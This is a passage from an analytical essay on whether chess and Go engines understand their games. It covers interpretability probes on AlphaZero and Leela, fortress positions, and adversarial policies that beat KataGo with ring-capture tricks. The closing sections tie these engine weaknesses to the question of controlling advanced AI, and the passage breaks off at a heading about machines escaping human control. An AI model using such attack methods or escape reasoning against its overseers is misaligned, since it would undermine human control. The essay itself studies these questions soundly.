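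In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the Yale computer scientist McDermott argued that this kind of discovery should not settle the matter. He agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the popular argument that it merely searched "blindly", because any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into unintelligent steps, which will look blind once people can see them. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. He experiences this as the right idea occurring to him, so people call it insight, but if they watched a computer go through all 10,000, they would call it brute force. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point in his essay *Higher Games* (2007), arguing that neurons know nothing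 about chess, so Kasparov's brain must use some kind of brute force too.

McDermott's argument establishes that blind steps can add up to intelligence. They don't always, since a pocket calculator also works by blind steps and is not intelligent. McDermott himself judged Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

McDermott also compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. A year earlier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He told the New York Times reporter who had interviewed Searle that he used to believe chess required thought, but now realised that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping. Chomsky, again according to Quotewise, regards whether computers play chess, like whether aeroplanes fly, as a question of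 "decision, not fact". The three agree about what the machine does, so no chess game could settle their disagreement. McDermott applies the word "think" to the result, Hofstadter applies it to a particular way of getting there, and Chomsky thinks people can choose.

### Four meanings of "it does not understand"

People who say that an engine does not understand chess may be making any of four claims. Three of them are open to evidence.

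| Claim | Is it empirical? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The engine has no conscious grasp of the game | Not at present | A well-supported theory of consciousness whose conditions the engine meets |
| It has no internal concepts, only calculation | Yes | A quantity inside the engine that tracks something like king safety in unfamiliar positions, and that changes its moves as expected when researchers alter it |
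| It cannot explain or teach | Yes | Players who study its explanations improve more than players who see only its moves |
| It fails when the situation changes | Yes, once someone says which change | The engine stays as strong after that change, without new training or programming |

Searle's claim is about consciousness. Few people on either side of the argument believe that Stockfish is conscious, but they have no agreed test for consciousness, and better play would not provide one. Papert warned that discussions of what a machine can do easily turn into discussions of what it would feel like to be one. McDermott thought that researchers could answer many questions about thinking before they had to explain awareness.

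The claim about concepts rests on a doubtful contrast between concepts and calculation, because a concept might consist of calculation. A programmer put a term for king safety into Stockfish's old handwritten formula. Nobody writes such a term into a trained network, so researchers have to look for a number that rises and falls with king safety (the next section describes what they have found). The network might not use that number, so researchers also need to alter it and see whether the moves change.

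It is hard to judge whether a player understands chess by whether it can explain its moves. Deep Blue could not discuss its games, but McDermott points out that chess masters could read the log of its calculations. IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott likens handing them over to bugging the room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. People can therefore learn from an engine's analysis even if the engine cannot put it into words. The language model Queen does produce explanations of its moves, but an explanation can sound sensible and have nothing to do with how the model chose the move. Requiring explanations would also create a problem for Dreyfus. On his account, human masters can't say how they come to focus on the right part of the board, so the requirement would imply that they don't understand some of their own best moves.

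Engines can cope with some changes to a game but not others. Stockfish has no trouble with Fischer random chess, where the shuffled pieces make memorised openings useless. But if a tournament counted stalemate as a win, a grandmaster would adjust her play at once, while Stockfish would follow the old rule until somebody reprogrammed it. This is close to Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. Engines also misjudge certain positions under the ordinary rules, which a later section examines.

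Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest. The man in Searle's room is conscious but has no concepts of chess. A grandmaster playing fast games by intuition may be unable to justify a move but still adapt easily to a new rule. An engine could have rich internal concepts without being conscious.

### Moving the goalposts

The Spectator (1989) described chess as the computer industry's main test for comparing its machines with human intelligence, and said it had been a great consolation that the best players could still beat the machines. After Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess had never been a good test. AAAI's workshop *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) included papers called "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

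AI researchers often complain about this habit, as Papert did back in 1968. A critic can say that a chess program is not intelligent because it did not learn the game. If it did, the critic can object that it learned under artificial conditions and not by talking to people in English, and so on indefinitely. But Papert conceded that a program that does just one thing well is more like a savant than an intelligent person. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, made the same criticism of the field. American Scientist quotes him as saying in the 1990s that it had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

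Dropping a test is reasonable when the result shows that the test did not measure what people thought. TIME's 1997 essay *How Hard Is Chess* observes that no human can play chess without thinking. Good chess is therefore a sign of thought in a person, but it is a sign of thought in a machine only if there is no other way to play well. Hofstadter had believed there was none. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. As chess programs improved without developing other interests, he corrected his view of chess. He then named music and literature as things that require a soul, but he also said he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level, so he was at least willing to let the new test count.

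A critic moves the goalposts by predicting that machines will fail, seeing them succeed, and keeping the theory behind the prediction. Papert challenged Dreyfus on this point by asking whether Greenblatt's program was a "significant development". If it was, Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers had failed. If it was not, because it could not beat the world champion or did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had never shown that computers could not reach ordinary human ability, and he had no grounds for calling AI researchers deluded.

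A new test is also suspect when the only apparent reason for choosing it is that machines still fail it. After Deep Blue's first match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked the New York Times reporter what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Go remained a test that machines failed for another twenty years. *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step* (Hartston, 1997) gave a better reason to look beyond chess when it argued that people undervalue the really intelligent things they do. Picking up a chess piece, for example, seems too easy to mention, but building a machine that can do it is hard.

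Critics can avoid the charge by saying in advance what a test should show and what else would follow from passing it. If skill at chess showed general intelligence, Deep Blue should have been able to learn checkers, and it could not. It is therefore fair to reject chess as a test of general intelligence, but not to add that chess was easy all along or that Deep Blue's method was a mere trick. In the American Scientist article, Brian Hayes considers the complaint that a program like Chinook wins without understanding and so misses the point of studying games. He finds this hard to defend, because similar brute-force methods have proved useful in bioinformatics and other fields, while attempts to copy human thinking had achieved less by 2012.

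### Understanding and winning

Unlike most of these critics, Dreyfus predicted how well computers would play, and he was wrong. Searle and Chomsky assumed that machines would win. Knowing that an engine is unconscious or cannot explain itself does not help its opponent. A lack of concepts would help the opponent only if it led to bad moves in some identifiable kind of position, and then the useful thing to know would be which kind.

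Kasparov thought he won his 1996 match against Deep Blue partly because he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust his play, while it could not do the same to him. If understanding means coping with change, this inflexibility was a real failure to understand, and he could exploit it. In 1997 Deep Blue still could not adjust to him by itself, but its engineers could change the program between games, and it won the match.

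## What researchers find inside chess and Go networks

Researchers can test the claim that a trained engine has no concepts, because they can record and change any number its network computes. But those numbers are unlabeled. AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer uses, and the network calculates the policy and the value from the last layer's activations.

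### Probes for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched for human concepts with *probes*. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from one layer's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The researchers train the weights on positions for which they already know the answer, and they leave the network unchanged. They also penalise large weights so that the probe relies on few activations. If such a simple formula can predict the concept in new positions, the layer must hold the information in a form that is easy to extract.

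The researchers took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, including king safety and mobility. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and usually tested it on 30,000 others. For a concept with graded values, the probe's score is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

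A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. According to McGrath and colleagues' 2021 preprint, the probes for Stockfish's total evaluation scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, meaning their squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet its activations contained much of what people had programmed into Stockfish. Simple probes could not find some concepts, many of which involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

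The concepts also appeared in an order a chess teacher would recognise. Over a million training steps, the number of pieces on each side was among the first things to influence AlphaZero's evaluation. King safety and mobility became important only after about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces had come close to those in beginners' books. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the later version mainly lacked an understanding of king safety.

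When researchers repeated AlphaZero's training, its concepts developed in much the same way, but its preferences varied. Grandmasters regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening as about equally good. In two training runs, AlphaZero's policy gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and in two others it gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. A network's strong preference can therefore be an accident of training, even when the concepts behind its play develop similarly across runs.

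### Why a successful probe is not enough

A network can contain information that it does not use. The board already determines every fact about a position, so layers cannot add information, only rearrange it until a simple formula can extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes with probes trained on the bare board and on an untrained network. Many concepts were much easier to predict from the trained network, so training had made them more accessible. But this comparison cannot show that later layers use them. For example, Stockfish's measure of *imbalance* concerns the combinations of pieces on each side. Probes could predict it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation.

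A probe can also detect a different concept from the one it was meant to find. Suppose a network counted the enemy pieces near a king but represented nothing else about king safety. A probe for king safety would still score well, because kings with more enemy pieces nearby are usually less safe. McGrath and colleagues therefore claim only a correlation between human concepts and activations.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlphaZero uses strategic concepts by altering them inside the network. They tested it on puzzles grouped by theme, such as vacating a square so that another piece can use it, with 100 puzzles per theme. For each theme they found a *concept vector*, a list of weights, one for each activation, chosen so that the weighted sum of the activations is higher when the theme is present. They then shifted AlphaZero's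 activations slightly in the direction of that vector while the network processed the puzzles. With the right amount of shift, the policy chose correct moves more often. The improvement was larger for vectors that had identified their theme more reliably in positions that weren't used to find them.

This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed a quantity and the moves changed as they had predicted. It still covers only the themes they tried and the policy without search. McGrath and colleagues, who did not try such an intervention on king safety, had also warned that intervening may push a network into a state that no real position produces, where its behaviour means little.

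### Looking ahead without search

A probe on AlphaZero could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. This suggested that the network calculates a little before any search begins. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for longer calculations in Leela's policy network, run without its usual search. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

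The researchers chose tactical puzzles that Leela solves, that have a single best line, and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. Suppose the solution is a knight check, a forced king move and then a rook capture on h7. The activations at h7 should matter a great deal to Leela's choice of the check if it has computed the line, but no more than those at most other squares if it uses a rule of thumb.

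The researchers tested this by *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly different position, copied one square's activations from the second run into the first, and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. If the move's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, its odds drop from 4:1 to 1:1, and its log-odds fall by ln 4, or about 1.39. Patching the squares that pieces would move to later in the solution had an unusually large effect. So did cutting a single connection that carried information between the squares of a later move and an earlier one. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela had found a single best line.

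These results show that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often, because the researchers chose puzzles in which it was likely to do so. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. They also did not work out the steps of the calculation.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network seems to solve in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. The paper favours the explanation that the look-ahead works on these puzzles and preferences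 acquired in training then override it, rather than that the look-ahead fails.

Leela's policy network picks out promising moves partly by following continuations internally, which complicates the comparison with Dreyfus's "zeroing in". Dreyfus could still be right about people, but in a machine, noticing a good move and calculating it need not be separate processes.

The claim that trained engines only calculate and have no internal concepts is also harder to defend now. Schut and colleagues found quantities inside AlphaZero that track strategic themes in new positions and affect its moves in the expected direction. This is roughly what we would require to say that a chess player has a concept. The evidence does not address the separate objections that engines cannot explain themselves or adapt to new rules.

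### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to grandmasters. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because the stronger version might have learned something relevant to those positions late in training. They then compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a concept vector that gave a higher score at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones.

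This method produces many useless vectors, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions of that kind. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, which were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. At those rates, about 17 concepts in 1,000 survive.

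Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
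| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle the natural move was to develop a bishop to e3, and a grandmaster chose it. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which invites Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. This lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would lose without that weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

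The study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second set was not systematically easier, but the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, as they did with their network students.

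The gains were also small, averaging 0.85 puzzles per concept. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain, which looks too low, because any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits this pattern and totals 11 puzzles has a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than Schut and colleagues imply. They call the study a proof of concept.

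Even a larger study would not settle what the grandmasters had learned. The researchers admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully, and the players were shown only examples. The scoring measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than understanding. Some players mentioned its move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a mistake. The experiment weakens only the teaching part of the complaint that engines cannot explain or teach.

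### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals began studying with superhuman programs soon after AlphaGo's victory. Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play. It then replaced some of them with new ones, which top players have since adopted.

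Engine evaluations of their moves suggest that professionals also play better now. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Another study, by Shin and colleagues, compared Go players who had access to such a program with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. Military service may have affected the soldiers' play in other ways, but they are closer to a control group than anything in the grandmaster experiment.

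In a further paper from 2023, Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used an engine to estimate how much each move changed the chances of winning, and checked whether anyone had played it before in the same situation. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises the result as a remarkable increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. New moves also became associated with better decisions after superhuman programs arrived.

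Players may be copying the programs rather than becoming more creative. A move counts as new in this sense if it is missing from the records of human games, even if the player copied it from an engine. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Copying would explain both the novelty and the improvement, particularly in the opening, where players can prepare at home.

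In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (October 2026) studied the whole game, most of which players cannot prepare. They measured how far the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, treating groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. They added stones at random and used KataGo's forecasts of who would own each part of the board to see which forecasts changed together. The more strongly the points are linked, the higher the position's *strategic tension*, and the more likely a single move is to affect several fights at once.

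Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. This total rose over time, and a straight line accounts for 64 per cent of the variation between periods. They attribute the rise to players learning from AI. They argue that general improvement would not explain it because, among ordinary players, tension is highest in beginners' games and falls as rank rises.

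The timing only partly fits their explanation. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then stayed above its old level. But the rise began after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, who had little to learn from them. The study has no comparison group like the Korean soldiers, so it cannot separate the influence of engines from other changes in professional play. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the later middle of the game as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low, which suggests that players have not fully absorbed what they may have learned.

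Engines have their own weaknesses, which the experiments on their networks were not designed to find. The probes used positions from ordinary human games, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela could solve. A concept that works in such positions may still fail in kinds of positions that were rare in training.

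## Positions and opponents that defeat superhuman engines

Chess players have long known that engines misjudge certain positions, and in 2022 researchers trained a weak Go program that beat a superhuman one in nearly every game. These failures occur in situations that rarely arise when an engine plays against itself.

### Fortresses

Suppose both sides' pawns are locked in a zigzag line across the whole chessboard, so that no pawn can move or capture. White has two rooks behind the line, and besides pawns, Black has only a king. Rooks cannot jump over pawns, so White can only try to open the line by leaving a rook where a black pawn could take it. Taking the rook would pull the pawn out of the line and open a gap, so Black ignores it and moves the king back and forth for the rest of the game.

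A beginner can see that this is a draw. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a similar fortress, which Stockfish evaluates as clearly winning for White even though White's extra rooks achieve nothing. A beginner can predict that this evaluation is too high, so Stockfish is not efficient here, in Arbital's sense, even relative to a beginner.

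The mistake comes from the way engines search. In a locked position White is two rooks ahead at the end of every line, so minimax returns a winning evaluation however many positions the engine examines. Only the 50-move rule can correct this, by making the game a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The engine therefore has to search 100 moves ahead, 50 for each side. Even with only three possible moves per turn, alpha-beta pruning would leave at least 2 × 3^50, or about 10^24, end positions. Reusing stored results for repeated positions saves much of this work, but those results contain the same mistaken evaluation. According to the post, Stockfish recognises the draw only after enough moves have been played to bring the 50-move limit within its search.

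An engine that mistakes a draw for a win may also take risks to avoid the draw. According to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023), the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008 by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard. The paper adds that such wins became rarer as engines improved.

The post's author once came across a fortress while solving puzzles, and infers that Stockfish's many contributors must have tried to fix the problem. A commenter gives a more convincing explanation. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games between versions of the engine, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not strengthened the engine enough to justify the extra code. The commenter thinks it would be easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this flaw.

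Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses and a more cautious search, comes close to this. Zahavy and colleagues tested it on 53 fortresses and similar positions. With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54 per cent and Stockfish 15 solved 42 per cent; with 20 minutes, they solved 58 and 57 per cent. The special code therefore helped mainly when time was short, and Crystal still failed on about four positions in ten, so the flaw is harder to remove than the commenter supposed.

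The post's claim that Leela also does no better on fortresses is too sweeping, since the transformer that Leela's developers designed evaluated one correctly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives another example, in which the network planned to trap a white rook but dropped the plan if the white pawn behind the rook was missing. But the developers chose these examples to show their network at its best. In a more systematic 2021 study, described by Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on versions with pieces added or removed. Even the best network did not solve them all with a million simulations, and Leela sometimes found the right move while misjudging the position.

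### Penrose's position and Plaskett's puzzle

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicised a chess position that he hoped would reveal a difference between human understanding and computation. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which puts Black 29 points ahead by the usual piece values taught to beginners. But locked pawns trap all of Black's pieces except the bishops. All three bishops move on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones. As long as the king stays on light squares, Black cannot attack anything, and the game is a draw. White can still lose by capturing a rook with either of two pawns, which would let Black's other pieces out.

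Zahavy and colleagues gave this position to a version of AlphaZero that they had trained for less than a day. Its network alone predicted a win for White, but after a million simulations the system predicted a loss.

Plaskett's puzzle differs from a fortress because it contains a forced win that engines can find with enough search. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and it is named after Jim Plaskett, the English grandmaster who made it famous. White gives two checks with a knight, then abandons the knight to give check with a bishop. Maharaj and colleagues gave Stockfish both the original puzzle and the corrected one. After 77 seconds, it put White's winning chances at 16 per cent and did not list the winning move among its top five. After 18 minutes, it put them at 91 per cent. More time solves the problem here, whereas in a fortress the engine can search for a long time without improving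 its evaluation. The puzzle is also poor evidence that people are better than engines, since almost every player who saw it at the 1987 tournament failed to solve it too.

### Practice and variety

Zahavy and colleagues investigated why AlphaZero fails on such positions. The quickly trained version solved 3.64 per cent of their Penrose set, the 53 positions on which they also tested Crystal, and 11.76 per cent of a Challenge set of multi-step puzzles. They then trained another version that started half its self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions. It solved 96.23 per cent of the Penrose set and 76.47 per cent of the Challenge set. The true gain on the Penrose set may be smaller, because their paper also reports a score of 40.88 per cent for AlphaZero with the same quick training.

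AlphaZero can therefore learn to judge these positions, but they almost never arise in ordinary self-play, and what it learns from them generalises poorly. After training on 36 positions from the Penrose set, it solved 88.24 per cent of the other 17, which included variations of positions it had trained on. When the researchers excluded Penrose's original position and all its variations from training, it solved 11.76 per cent of them.

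The paper mainly proposes training a varied team. One network plays as ten different players, and an extra input selects which one. Nine of them are rewarded both for winning and for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates, so their games lead to different kinds of positions. The tenth is trained only to win. Together they play as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

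The table gives the percentage of positions solved. The AlphaZero players had full training and 100 million simulations per position, and Stockfish had 20 minutes per move.

| Set | One AlphaZero | Team, choosing one answer | At least one team member correct | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 45.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Hard Talkchess (200 puzzles that enthusiasts found hard for engines) | 66.0 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
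| Lichess | 93.7 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

A team can achieve the result in the third column during a game, because it chooses an answer using its members' own evaluations. The result in the fourth column requires someone who already knows the solution. On the Penrose set, the team's chosen answers solved only about two more positions than a single AlphaZero, and the player trained only to win did as well alone as the team did. Variety helped much more on the Hard Talkchess set. In matches, choosing a suitable player for each opening made the team about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. Each fully trained version comes from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

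These figures cannot show how well engines cope in 2026, because Stockfish 15 dates from 2022 and later versions were trained on Leela's evaluations. A comment on the forum post mentions recent progress with fortresses but gives no numbers.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing trained to beat one particular engine, not to play well in general. In Go, such policies have let the weaker side win, whereas a fortress in chess usually saves only a draw. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained two against KataGo. They had what they call gray-box access, meaning that they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. Their program learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used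 KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained a new adversary.

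The second adversary uses the rule that a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but does not use them. For most of the game, it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it loses the ring.

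| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary ran 600 simulations per move, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

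By the Elo formula, the adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points. But the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No set of ratings can represent all three results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the adversary. A rating therefore predicts an engine's results only against opponents who play roughly like those it has already played.

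People can learn the method and use it without access to KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help on a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that his team did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other strong engines. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in the three years that people had been playing against KataGo before a program trained with access to its network found it.

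### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which this attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

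In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The defending engine used 65,536 simulations per move in all three results below.

| Defence | Wins for a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on prepared positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
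| A transformer instead of KataGo's type of network | 78% |

All three of these adversaries still capture a ring. Another adversary uses a new attack, which won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 simulations. It induces KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The attack works even though the network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, but it works less well when KataGo searches more.

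The researchers designed the nine rounds as an arms race, which *Beyond the Board* (2024), their shorter account, compares with the one in cybersecurity. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had faced in training but lost to new ones that made rings of different shapes. One of these, which needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used for that KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the same adversary won only 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations, so the defence made KataGo safer when it had more time to search.

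KataGo's developer suspected that networks of the type used by KataGo and AlphaZero learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, but it had the same weakness. *Vision transformer* rates the transformer just short of superhuman at 32,768 simulations. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an engine that plays only against itself faces opponents that share its blind spots and so never exploit them.

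The 56 per cent win rate applies to a network from May 2024, and newer networks may do better or worse. Volunteers are still training KataGo, and its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. In October 2025 the developers added an optional setting for analysing games. When KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, the setting makes it more likely to find that move from earlier positions too. The release notes from May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), announce experimental support for training transformers. The release notes for 2025 and 2026 list no fix for rings, but a fix would probably come through the training games rather than the software.

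### Missing understanding or rare mistakes

Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo has failed to learn a feature that amateurs pick up easily. Their best evidence comes from the defended versions, because those that learned to handle some shapes of surrounded ring failed on others, while a person who knows to watch for such a ring can defend a large one as easily as a small one. AlphaZero similarly succeeded on variations of positions it had practised from the Penrose set but failed on unfamiliar ones.

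The original KataGo did not evaluate positions with rings correctly, but its network's activations did reflect something about rings. Wang and colleagues compared the activations in a position with and without the one stone that completed the ring. A few groups of activations in one layer changed sharply, and they were among those that differed most after the network was trained to resist the attack.

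People make bizarre mistakes too, but comparing them with KataGo is unfair to the engine in one respect, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a grandmaster and train a program over millions of games against it. If someone could, the program might well find a trick that beats the grandmaster every time. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggests that the newer attacks exploit an old problem, limited look-ahead, by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. This explanation fits the attack whose win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much. It fits the original attack less well, since KataGo still lost most games with 10 million simulations per move.

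KataGo differs most clearly from a person in that it does not learn from a loss. A human player who loses a ring of stones this way can look out for rings in the next game, and a friend could explain the danger in a sentence. KataGo will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it. The failures are therefore good evidence that the engine cannot adapt as people do, but weaker evidence that it understands nothing about Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the engine learn while it is under attack, which would remove part of this difference.

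### Whether gaps protect the opponent

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses fortresses to argue that such gaps should not reassure people about AI. Its author says that Stockfish beats every human player even though some people understand some positions better than it does. An AI system might likewise fail at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and still be better than people at everything needed to take control of the future.

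A weakness does not help an opponent who cannot exploit it. A chess player has to survive long enough to build a fortress, and Stockfish usually wins first. Even against the much weaker Leela of 2018, Tang managed fortress draws only in one-minute games.

Pelrine's repeated wins over KataGo don't show that gaps in ability never matter. He was far weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go, but he knew a specific weakness, could steer almost any game towards it, and faced an engine that did not change between games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. Pelrine also relied on a program that had practised against a copy of KataGo, and people may have no such copy of an AI system they are trying to control. After KataGo's developers trained it to resist the original attack, Wang and colleagues needed the equivalent of more than 1,000 further days of computing on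 a single graphics processor to make the attack work again.

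## The argument that a machine which outplays people escapes their control

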